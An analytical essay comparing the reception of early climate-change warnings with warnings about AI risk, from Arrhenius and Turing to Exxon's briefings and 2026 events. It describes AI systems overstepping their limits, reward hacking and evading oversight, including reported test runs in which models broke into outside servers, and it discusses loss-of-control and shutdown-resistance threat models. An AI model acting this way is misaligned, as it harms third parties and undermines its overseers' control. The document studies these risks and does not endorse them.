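# How early warnings about climate change and about AI risk were received: a comparison

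## What the two sets of warnings say and how their reception can be compared

Climate change usually means the warming of the planet caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate of the effect in 1896. The first treaty with binding limits on carbon dioxide, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005. AI risk here means the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, either because people misuse it or lose control of it. The mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility of losing control in 1951, when very few computers existed. Since 2023, many leading AI researchers and several heads of AI companies have publicly raised the same possibility. Some of them now ask whether governments will respond to AI as slowly as they did to climate change.

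### The climate warning

Sunlight warms the Earth, and the Earth sends the energy back to space as heat radiation. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs part of the outgoing heat. When its concentration rises, less energy leaves than arrives, and the planet warms until the two flows balance again. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, puts the imbalance since the 1970s at just over half a watt per square metre of the Earth's surface. It is part of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Between 1971 and 2018, the imbalance added up to about 25 times all the primary energy that people used. The warming also causes further changes, called feedbacks. For example, sea ice melts and exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight.

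Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3.0°C and a chance of at least 90% that the true value lies between 2°C and 5°C. Each doubling has roughly the same effect, so the eventual warming is about S × log₂(C/C₀), where S is the sensitivity, C₀ the old concentration and C the new one. For a rise from 280 to 420 parts per million, roughly the increase from pre-industrial times to the early 2020s, the logarithm is 0.585, and the best estimate gives about 1.8°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone. A sensitivity of 2°C would give 1.2°C, and one of 5°C would give 2.9°C. For any given path of emissions, much of the uncertainty about future warming comes from uncertainty about climate sensitivity.

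The warming is delayed, mostly because the ocean warms slowly and has taken up 91% of the excess heat since the 1970s, compared with 1% for the air. In its glossary, the IPCC uses "climate change commitment" for future change that inertia has already made unavoidable. If the composition of the air stayed as it is now, temperatures would keep rising for a long time while the ocean caught up. If net carbon dioxide emissions stopped altogether, however, the concentration of carbon dioxide would start to fall, and the best estimate is that little further warming would follow.

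The results of cutting emissions also take years to detect. Allan and colleagues estimate that a sustained cut would show up in the carbon dioxide concentration after five to ten years, but in global temperature only after twenty to thirty, because natural variation hides the change at first. A government that heeds the warning therefore pays for the cuts immediately but will be long out of office before anyone can measure the benefit.

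Predicting that warming would come was a separate task from showing that it had begun, which scientists divide into detection and attribution. Detection means showing that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, for instance because natural variability alone would produce such a change less than 10% of the time, without identifying the cause. Attribution means working out how much each possible cause contributed. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first IPCC report, in 1990, concluded that human-caused change would soon become evident but could not confirm that it was already happening. For 94 years after Arrhenius, therefore, the warning rested on physics and calculation, and a sceptic could truthfully say that nobody had yet shown the effect in the weather record.

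### The AI warning

Researchers' argument about AI has two branches, both about what very capable systems could make possible. It has no counterpart to climate sensitivity, because nobody has a formula that uses a model's computing power to predict how much harm it will do.

Misuse is the simpler risk. A system that helps a biologist can also help someone who wants a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, several developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, an Associated Press story (Veiga, 2026), gives the extreme case of a disease that kills most of the world's population.

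Loss of control takes more steps. Developers train AI systems to carry out long tasks with less and less supervision. They understand poorly how these systems work internally, and they cannot fully trust their tests, since models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A system is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. So if its goal differs from what people want, and it is capable enough, it would tend to prevent people from correcting it. Lawyers at Inside Privacy, summarising the 2026 report, list the abilities that would make this possible: evading oversight, executing long-term plans and resisting attempts at shutdown. People might never regain control of such a system, and some researchers think that this could end in human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, was among those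 who warned in 2023 that AI could become more intelligent than humans and take over. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned of a narrower and more immediate risk. Veiga reports that Amodei thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some call loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary of the 2026 report by ASIS, an association of security professionals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, cites surveys in which substantial minorities of AI researchers gave non-trivial odds to extremely bad outcomes, including extinction.

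The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and hacked into outside systems. What this proves is disputed. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that OpenAI was entirely at fault in its own case. The company had trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks on a test of hacking skill, with too little supervision. When the tasks seemed impossible, the models exploited weaknesses in real software. The paper calls this "reward hacking", which means doing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and argues that talk of models "going rogue" wrongly implies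 intentions.

Hattiangadi and colleagues are probably right about who was responsible. But the 2026 report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and a system could meet that definition without intending anything. Hattiangadi and colleagues also argue that any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be "minuscule", because nobody can say how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as able as people across most tasks) and progress could stall at any of several bottlenecks. That conclusion is too strong for its premises, since if nobody knows what AGI would take, nobody knows that it is far off.

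This dispute resembles disputes over attribution in climate science, since the parties agree on what the AI models did but disagree about the cause. Detection is harder to apply to AI, which has no natural background level for a trend to exceed, so researchers have to rely on incidents and laboratory tests.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI unit DeepMind, compared AI risk to climate change in a Guardian interview in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* quotes him as saying of climate change, "It took the international community too long to coordinate an effective global response." He added that the world could not let the same delay happen with AI. He did not think the systems of 2023 posed a risk, but he thought the next few generations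 might, once they could plan and remember.

Hassabis also took his first remedy from the climate case. He wanted to start with something like the IPCC, a scientific agreement that produces reports. A counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory, might follow for safety research, and perhaps one day a body that audits AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. He granted that none of these models was "directly applicable". The idea of an IPCC for AI was already circulating. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* credits it to Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The proposal has some tension in it, since the IPCC was at work during much of the delay that Hassabis regretted.

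One reader on Slashdot, a technology forum, asked whether treating AI like the climate crisis meant it would be "largely ignored and actively campaigned against by the people most responsible for it". Other readers suspected that the large companies wanted rules in order to hinder smaller rivals. That suspicion has no close equivalent in the climate case, because the oil companies were not asking for regulation.

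Hinton had compared the two dangers some months earlier. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AI might turn out to be "more urgent" than climate change and that the remedy for it was less clear. For climate change, he said, one could "just stop burning carbon".

Many writers made the comparison again in September 2026, after former Anthropic researchers said publicly that the companies were neglecting the danger. This time they were often writers on climate. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, urged readers whose main concern was climate change to take the AI warning seriously as well. Robinson Meyer, in Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026), compared Anthropic to the oil company Exxon, whose own scientists had warned its executives about warming. The economist Paul Krugman used the comparison to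 criticize a political target in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity* (2026), calling AI and climate "the same story of mass destruction". The Swiss commentator Toggweiler (2026), in *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen*, drew the same lesson as Hassabis, that people should not repeat with AI the mistake they made over climate. In October, Chico Harlan's article in The Star, *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), presented AI as the human-made threat that had quickly moved to the front of the global conversation.

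Policy researchers tend to compare the two for more practical purposes. In a 2026 article in the magazine Resources, an energy-policy researcher called AI "climate change on steroids" and borrowed the climate economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong policy. The researcher considers speed the main difference, because the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts fear catastrophe within several years.

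Critics also use the comparison. Hattiangadi and colleagues accept the climate warning but reject the AI one, and add that the race to build AGI makes warming worse through its demand for electricity. Others dismiss both warnings as alarmism.

Warnings are not always received as slowly as the one about climate change, which nearly everyone who uses it as a lesson treats as a case of failure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, to clear science, the existence of substitutes and help for poorer countries with the cost. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly chapter, groups the ozone hole with the pesticide DDT, acid rain and the Chernobyl accident as alarms that led to important changes in practice and governance.

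### What counts as reception

Reception is the way experts, companies, the press, the public and governments respond to a warning. It is too broad to measure as a whole, but five parts of it leave records that anyone can check:

- Expert assessment: what the panels that review the evidence for governments conclude, and how far specialists agree.
- Press and public attention, or salience: how much newspapers write about an issue at a given time, and how readily people bring it up.
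- Stated concern: how worried people say they are when a pollster asks.
- Organised opposition: the companies, lobby groups and parties that spend money or votes on discrediting the warning or blocking rules.
- Binding rules: laws and treaty duties that some authority can enforce.

Attention to a danger and concern about it are easy to confuse. People can tell a pollster they are very worried about a danger and then not think about it again until the next poll. Attention can therefore jump, as it did for climate change in 1988 and for AI in 2023, without much change in how worried people are.

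The comparison should also count voluntary pledges separately from binding rules. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of their most capable models. These documents were a fairly quick response, but a count of binding rules would not include them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most such measures as voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to turn them into legal requirements.

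A quick reception is not always a good one, either. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

### Policy lag and the main dates

Policy lag is the number of years between a starting point, such as a warning, and an end point, such as a binding rule. Both points have to be stated because the lag depends on them. If the end point is the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force in 2005, the climate lag is 109 years counted from Arrhenius's 1896 estimate, but 17 years counted from 1988, when the issue reached a wide public. According to Toggweiler's commentary, researchers have been warning for 75 years, which puts the start at about 1951. None of these starting points is wrong, but a writer can skew the comparison by pairing the longest climate figure with the shortest AI figure, or the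 reverse.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots, divides delay into observational, institutional and distributive lags. These are roughly the time before authorities can see what is happening, the time they take to respond, and the time before help reaches the people harmed. By this division, much of the century after 1896 was observational lag, and the years after the IPCC's first report were increasingly institutional lag.

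The comparison follows the climate case from the first calculations to binding law and matches each stage with its AI counterpart. The AI stages do not always occur in the same order, and several that took decades in the climate case happened almost together. The IPCC was founded in 1988, according to Carbon Brief. Its closest AI counterpart is the International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at the 2023 summit. The second edition was published on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

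| Stage | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate or warning | 1896 | 1951 |
| Company research or statements on the danger | from 1977 | from 2015 |
| Jump in public attention | 1988 | 2023, 2026 |
| Start of international assessment | 1988 | 2023 |
| First full assessment report | 1990 | 2025 |
| Widely cited measurements of expert agreement | from 2004 | from 2016 |
| International agreement without binding limits (UN climate convention; Bletchley Declaration) | 1992 | 2023 |
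| Binding rule adopted (Kyoto Protocol; EU AI Act) | 1997 | 2024 |
| Same rule in force | 2005 | 2024 |
| Its main duties begin to apply (emission limits; general-purpose AI models) | 2008 | 2025 |

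## Warnings made before any harm was observed (climate 1896 to 1979, AI 1951 to 2022)

The first people to calculate that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, Arrhenius and the English engineer Guy Stewart Callendar, expected the warming to do good. A few researchers began to call it a problem only in the 1950s. In the case of AI, Turing and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned from the start that machines might escape human control, but they had no calculation to support the warning.

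### Arrhenius and Callendar

Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages, whose cause members of the Stockholm Physics Society had been debating. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), he wrote that he would not have undertaken "these tedious calculations" without that debate. He needed to know how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat, which no laboratory of the time could measure under realistic conditions. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford 1997) describes how he used the astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of the heat that reaches the ground from the full moon. The moon's rays cross more air, and therefore more of both gases, when the moon is low. Arrhenius compared measurements taken with the moon at different heights to work out how much heat each gas absorbed. He then calculated, for each band of latitude and each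 season, the temperature at which the ground would lose as much heat as it gained. Finally, he allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. Crawford cites an estimate that the work took between 10,000 and 100,000 separate calculations.

Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 5°C near the equator and 6°C in the far north, roughly twice the IPCC's present best estimate. He also noticed that temperature rises by about the same number of degrees each time the amount of gas is multiplied by the same factor, a relationship the modern formula expresses as a logarithm. His evidence for the doubling was weak, because he could calculate only the effects of two-thirds and one and a half times the existing amount from Langley's data and had to extrapolate the rest.

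Arrhenius considered the effect of industry through the work of a colleague, the geologist Arvid Högbom, who had found that a year's coal burning added about a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air. According to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, Arrhenius thought that a doubling would take perhaps 3,000 years at that rate, with the ocean absorbing five-sixths of the added gas. Crawford gives 500 years with an ocean and 3,000 without one, which must be the wrong way round, since an absorbing ocean slows the rise.

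Arrhenius looked forward to global warming. In a popular lecture in 1896, he said that people of the distant future would "live under a warmer sky". Coal use then grew so fast that he cut his estimate of how long the warming would take to a few centuries, a revision that NASA Earth Observatory dates to 1904. In his 1908 book he still promised "more equable and better climates", in a passage quoted by the magazine Distillations. Walther Nernst, another eminent scientist, imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate.

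Crawford could find only one immediate reply to the paper, from the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin, and it was about ice ages. The objection that discredited the theory came in 1900 from the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström. His assistant sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide, removed a third of the gas, and found that hardly any more radiation got through. Ångström concluded that a small amount of the gas already absorbed all the radiation it could, so adding more would change almost nothing. Water vapour also seemed to block the same wavelengths.

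The measurement was somewhat inaccurate, but the larger mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab of gas, like the contents of the tube. The atmosphere has many layers, and the planet's temperature depends on the thin upper ones, from which heat escapes to space. When carbon dioxide increases, heat escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less, so the surface has to warm to restore the balance. Arrhenius pointed out the importance of the upper layers in his answer to Ångström, but other scientists seem to have missed or misunderstood the point. Chamberlin dropped the carbon dioxide theory. Researchers learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century after 1896, according to Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997). In 1951, the year of Turing's warning about machines, the American Meteorological Society's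 reference work still described the carbon dioxide theory as abandoned.

Callendar had tried to revive it in 1938. According to Physics World, he was a steam engineer who had learned physics in his father's laboratory and studied the weather as a hobby. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that people had put about 150 billion tons of the gas into the air in fifty years and that three-quarters of it had stayed there. He calculated that this should have warmed the world by 0.003°C a year. Records he collected by hand from 147 weather stations showed about twice that. He concluded that the warming had already begun and that burning fuel was a large part of the cause. Like Arrhenius, he welcomed the warming, because "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely".

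The professionals were polite but unconvinced. Sir George Simpson, who directed Britain's Meteorological Office, told the meeting that non-meteorologists failed to realise that radiation alone could not explain air temperatures, since moving air also carries heat. He thought it was "rather a coincidence" that carbon dioxide and temperature had risen together. Others doubted that carbon dioxide had increased at all, because the old readings were unreliable and a nearby factory, or even a flock of sheep, could distort them. Most assumed that the ocean would absorb any extra carbon dioxide.

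Simpson was probably closer to the truth about the coincidence than Callendar was. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) found that Callendar's temperature series agrees very closely with a modern one, but it attributes the warming to several causes, including natural fluctuation, recovery from volcanic eruptions and human activity. *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011) says that human influence rose above natural variation in the 1970s, so Callendar announced global warming some thirty years too soon. His critics refuted his proof but wrongly concluded that they had also refuted the theory.

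### Revelle, Keeling and the reports of 1965 and 1979

In 1950 two old arguments still supported the view that carbon dioxide was harmless. One was that water vapour already blocked the relevant heat, and the other was that the ocean would absorb the gas. Military-funded research refuted the first. Weapons engineers needed better data on infrared radiation, and their measurements showed that each broad absorption band is a cluster of narrow lines with gaps between them. The lines of water vapour and carbon dioxide mostly do not coincide, so water vapour does not block all the heat that carbon dioxide can absorb. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used the new data and a digital computer to calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 to 4°C of warming. He called this a possible "serious problem to future generations", though one several centuries off.

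In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, used radioactive carbon as a tracer and found that a typical molecule of carbon dioxide passes from the air into surface water within about ten years. This seemed to confirm that the sea would absorb the surplus, but Revelle, who knew seawater chemistry, realised that added carbon dioxide makes the water more acidic, which drives some of the gas back out. The surface layer can therefore hold only about a tenth of the extra gas that a simple calculation suggests, and it takes centuries to mix with the deep ocean.

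They wrote that humanity was carrying out "a large scale geophysical experiment" that nobody could repeat. Revelle did not foresee how fast it would proceed. He assumed constant emissions and concluded that the carbon dioxide concentration would level off after rising by 40% at most. Few readers followed the chemistry, and even Callendar admitted in 1958 that he could not see why the ocean was absorbing so little. Two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained the chemistry clearly in 1959. They also assumed that industry would keep growing, and calculated that the concentration would rise by about 25% by 2000.

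Nobody had yet measured carbon dioxide well enough to know whether it was increasing. Readings from a Scandinavian network of 15 stations had differed by as much as a factor of two, and one leading authority thought the task "almost hopeless". Revelle and Suess hired Charles David Keeling, a young chemist who thought that better instruments in cleaner air would remove the noise. He began measuring in Antarctica and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in the late 1950s. In 1960, with two full years of Antarctic data, he reported that the concentration was rising at about the rate expected if most of the new gas stayed in the air instead of entering the ocean. The Antarctic station soon closed for lack of money, but the Hawaiian measurements continued after a short gap and showed a rise every year. From then on, scientists no longer argued about whether the rise was real, but about its consequences.

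In 1965 a panel of President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers, with Revelle in charge of the part on carbon dioxide, wrote that by 2000 the increase in carbon dioxide "may be sufficient to produce measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate". As a remedy, the panel discussed spreading small reflecting particles over large areas of ocean to reflect more sunlight back to space. It guessed that this would cost about $500 million a year, which it did not consider excessive. It did not propose burning less coal and oil. Johnson had told Congress earlier that year that his generation was changing the composition of the air, but no limit on emissions followed.

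Senior climatologists were not alarmed. Helmut Landsberg wrote in 1970 that at worst the planet might warm by 2°C in 400 years, which "can hardly be called cataclysmic". Hubert Lamb pointed out that the northern hemisphere had cooled since the 1940s, and others suspected that cooling from smoke and sulphates would outweigh warming from carbon dioxide. In 1972 the British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer correctly forecast 0.6°C of warming by 2000. He wanted more research but saw "no immediate cause for alarm".

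In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney to judge whether the computer models were sound. Exxon had already begun looking into the question itself. Charney's group compared simulations from two American laboratories. The more realistic simulations gave between 2 and 3.5°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide. After allowing for known weaknesses in the models, the group estimated 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and 3°C is still the IPCC's best estimate. In the foreword to the group's report, Verner Suomi warned that because the ocean delays the warming, "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

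### Turing, Wiener and Good

ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) traces the fear of losing control of AI to 1951, when Turing predicted that it would eventually take over from humans. He argued in a talk in Manchester that machines able to learn from experience would soon surpass their makers. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he said that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, which was the closest he got to giving a date. This gave listeners little reason to act, just as Arrhenius's readers had little reason to worry about carbon dioxide doubling in three thousand years. The people who answered Turing took up a different question. In a BBC debate in 1952, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson disputed whether a machine could think at all, much as Chamberlin had responded to what Arrhenius said about the ice ages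 and ignored what he said about coal.

Wiener made a more exact argument in the journal *Science* in 1960. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He wrote that a machine that learns may find strategies its makers did not foresee, and may act too fast for them to stop it. He argued that its makers should therefore be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. ABC News describes his warning more strongly, as a claim that intelligent machines would pursue objectives of their own.

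One of Wiener's examples was a program that had learned to play draughts better than its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal four months later, arguing that machines have no will and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. This is true of the draughts program but does not address Wiener's worry that people would put in the wrong thing.

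In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least no harder, which nobody could test at the time. Good thought it was more likely than not that such a machine would be built before 2000. He wrote that human survival depended on building one soon, and that it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. For decades, few researchers worked on meeting that condition.

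### Bostrom, the open letter and Ng

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, developed these scattered remarks into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, humane or not, and that most goals would give it a reason to resist being switched off. He also argued that a system that understood its situation might behave well only while people could correct it. If so, a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied later that year that AI was a tool and not a threat, and that people who were alarmed had confused progress on narrow tasks with progress towards machines that have intentions.

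In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, but not for any rules. Its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Elon Musk, who also signed, gave $10 million for research grants. The warning led to a research programme, as Revelle's had when he hired Keeling.

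Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known reply that March. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke combines two claims, that the problem is very far away and that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Russell later countered that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The claim that nothing useful could be done was already weak in 2016, when OpenAI described a program trained to win a boat-racing game. The program scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race. This was a small example of the wrong purpose Wiener had warned about, and researchers could study it in a laboratory long before any machine was dangerous.

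### Why people set such warnings aside

A warning drawn from theory comes with no victims for the public to see. The 1965 report that mentioned carbon dioxide also dealt with polluted rivers and dirty city air, which voters could see and smell. Even one small, visible event can be enough to prompt action. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which did harm "too small to measure" but still led to stronger American safety rules. It also lists the ozone hole. Scientists had predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone found the hole in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

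Without an agreed measurement, a critic can cast doubt on a theory by naming something it leaves out, even without finding an error. Callendar's critics correctly pointed out that he had neglected or barely treated clouds, moving air and the deep ocean. But an omitted factor can make the outcome worse as easily as better. Clouds might have cancelled the warming or added to it, yet his critics mostly assumed that natural processes would restore the balance.

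Arrhenius, Plass and Turing all spoke of centuries or more, so a politician could agree with them completely without having to do anything that year. Anyone who names a nearer date, as Good did, risks being wrong in public.

None of this makes a theoretical warning likely to be true. People remember Arrhenius because later evidence supported him, and forget the calculations from the 1890s that it didn't support. Scientists had good reason to doubt Callendar in 1938, since he was an amateur with poor data. Their mistake was to keep repeating the water-vapour objection afterwards without checking it. E. O. Hulburt, an American physicist, had published a calculation in 1931 that supported Arrhenius, giving about 4°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but few meteorologists read the journal it appeared in.

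### How well the two cases match

The early warnings about climate change and AI were fairly similar up to the late 1950s. In both cases, a few respected people made a claim about the distant future, often in passing, and most experts thought it was not worth their time. After 1960, the two cases differed in what a sceptic had to dispute. Anyone who wanted to reject the climate warning in 1979 had to dispute either Keeling's measurements or the calculations that linked carbon dioxide to temperature, while a sceptic about AI in 2015 only had to doubt an argument.

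AI did have rising quantities, such as the computing power that developers used to train models and the models' test scores. Somewhat like the tonnage of coal in Högbom's calculations, these measure the supposed cause, but AI had no equivalent of climate sensitivity to convert it into an effect. Disputes about AI were also harder to settle. Better instruments eventually showed where Ångström had gone wrong, but no instrument could resolve the disagreement between Wiener and Samuel. On the evidence of the time, Ng therefore had better grounds for his doubts in 2015 than Landsberg had in 1970.

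AI researchers had one advantage over climate scientists because developers can build a system, give it a task and watch what it does, whereas nobody could double a planet's carbon dioxide as an experiment. Tests of AI systems can reveal faults, but they offer only limited reassurance because, as Bostrom argued, an unsafe system may behave well while it is being tested.

### When "before harm" ended

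There is no single date for the first harm from climate change. Human influence on temperature rose above natural variation in the 1970s, and the IPCC first reported it as discernible in 1995. A better marker for harm is the European heatwave of 2003, which killed tens of thousands of people. In 2004 Peter Stott and colleagues concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of such a summer. By that standard, the first strong link between the warming and a particular disaster came 108 years after Arrhenius's estimate. Some of the harm must have begun earlier, before anyone could identify it.

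For misuse of AI, the period before any observed harm had ended by 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its models to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. For loss of control, the obvious candidate for the end of that period is July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model still in internal testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete but gave no timetable.

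The news prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that three of its models had each broken into an outside organisation, Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models had been doing security exercises that required them to find hidden information. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains that they found real systems on the internet and mistook them for part of the exercise. Anthropic had missed the earliest case, from April, for about three months. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

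Some observers objected that people had disabled some of the guardrails, so the incidents reveal little about models in ordinary use. The objection is reasonable, and Axios also links the models' abilities in such operations to the removal of safeguards. But it is weaker for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. Anthropic confirmed that it had run the tests without the filters and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse by customers, but the models had kept their safety training, which is supposed to govern their own conduct, and it did not prevent the break-ins. The models mistook real systems for an exercise, which is evidence against rebellion but is consistent with Wiener's warning about machines that pursue an assigned purpose in ways their makers did not foresee.

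Nobody is known to have died or been seriously injured as a result of the July incidents. By AI Impacts' definitions, they were "warning signs", events that make people more concerned about an existential risk, and not "warning shots", which have to be global catastrophes. They were similar in scale to Three Mile Island, but nuclear plant engineers already knew what a meltdown was, while the AI companies were still arguing about what their models had done.

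## What companies knew and what they said (oil firms from 1977, AI developers from 2015)

In both cases, companies that sold the product employed some of the people who best understood its dangers. Exxon's scientists told the company's executives in 1977 that burning fossil fuels would probably warm the planet, but for years after 1988 the company told the public that the science was unsettled. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly warned the public about the dangers. Some of their founders warned of catastrophe before they had anything to sell, and have continued to do so while developing AI.

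### Exxon's briefings, 1977 to 1982

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's top managers that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for people to change the climate. He expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the world by 2 to 3°C, within the range that Charney's group published two years later. In 1978 he wrote that five to ten years remained before the need for hard choices about energy might become critical. Heatmap cites this warning in its comparison of Exxon with Anthropic.

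Exxon then paid for research of its own. In 1979 it fitted out a supertanker to measure how much carbon dioxide the ocean was absorbing, a question Revelle had raised in 1957. Exxon had a commercial reason to want the answer. *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, Supran's (2024) written testimony to the US Senate, quotes a 1980 Exxon plan which noted that future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". In 1982 the company's scientists warned executives of "potentially catastrophic" effects. That year's briefing permitted employees to use its contents when talking to outsiders, but not to distribute it.

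Little of the science in these briefings was secret. Charney's report was public, Black relied mainly on other people's research, and Exxon's scientists later published in academic journals. Other companies had heard the same thing. The physicist Edward Teller had warned the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, in 1959, and from 1979 to 1983 the institute ran a task force on climate research with scientists from Mobil, Texaco, Shell and others. The slogan "Exxon knew" means that the company understood and accepted what climate scientists were finding, not that it had discovered something they had missed.

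### Two studies of Exxon's record

Journalists at Inside Climate News and the Los Angeles Times revealed the briefings in 2015. Exxon, by then ExxonMobil, accused them of picking documents selectively and invited the public to read the whole set. Supran and Oreskes (2017) largely did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They compared 187 documents, including journal articles, internal papers and "advertorials", which were paid advertisements in the New York Times that looked like opinion pieces. They classified each document by whether its writers accepted that people were warming the planet, doubted it, or did both, with separate categories for doubt that the researchers considered reasonable.

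According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, the writers accepted human-caused warming in about 80% of the journal articles and internal papers, but the company cast doubt on it in about 80% of the advertorials. Supran and Oreskes also found 24 documents about the risk of stranded assets, meaning oil and gas that climate policy might make worthless, and none of these was an advertorial. They concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public, and wrote that it had "contributed quietly to climate science and loudly to raising doubts about it" (quoted in Mulvey, 2017, *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again*).

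One weakness of the comparison is that the early internal papers came from Exxon and the early advertorials from Mobil, a separate company until the two merged in 1999. The merged company's publications are better evidence. In "Unsettled Science" (2000), ExxonMobil told newspaper readers that scientists could not attribute the recent warming to human causes. The IPCC had reported a discernible human influence five years earlier, and ExxonMobil's chief climate scientist had contributed to that report.

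In the second study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared every projection of global warming that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Between 63% and 83% of them matched later observations, depending on the test. The share varies partly because a forecast can be wrong about the physics or about how much fuel people will burn. The projections were at least as accurate as those of academic and government scientists, though Exxon had taken some of them from those scientists.

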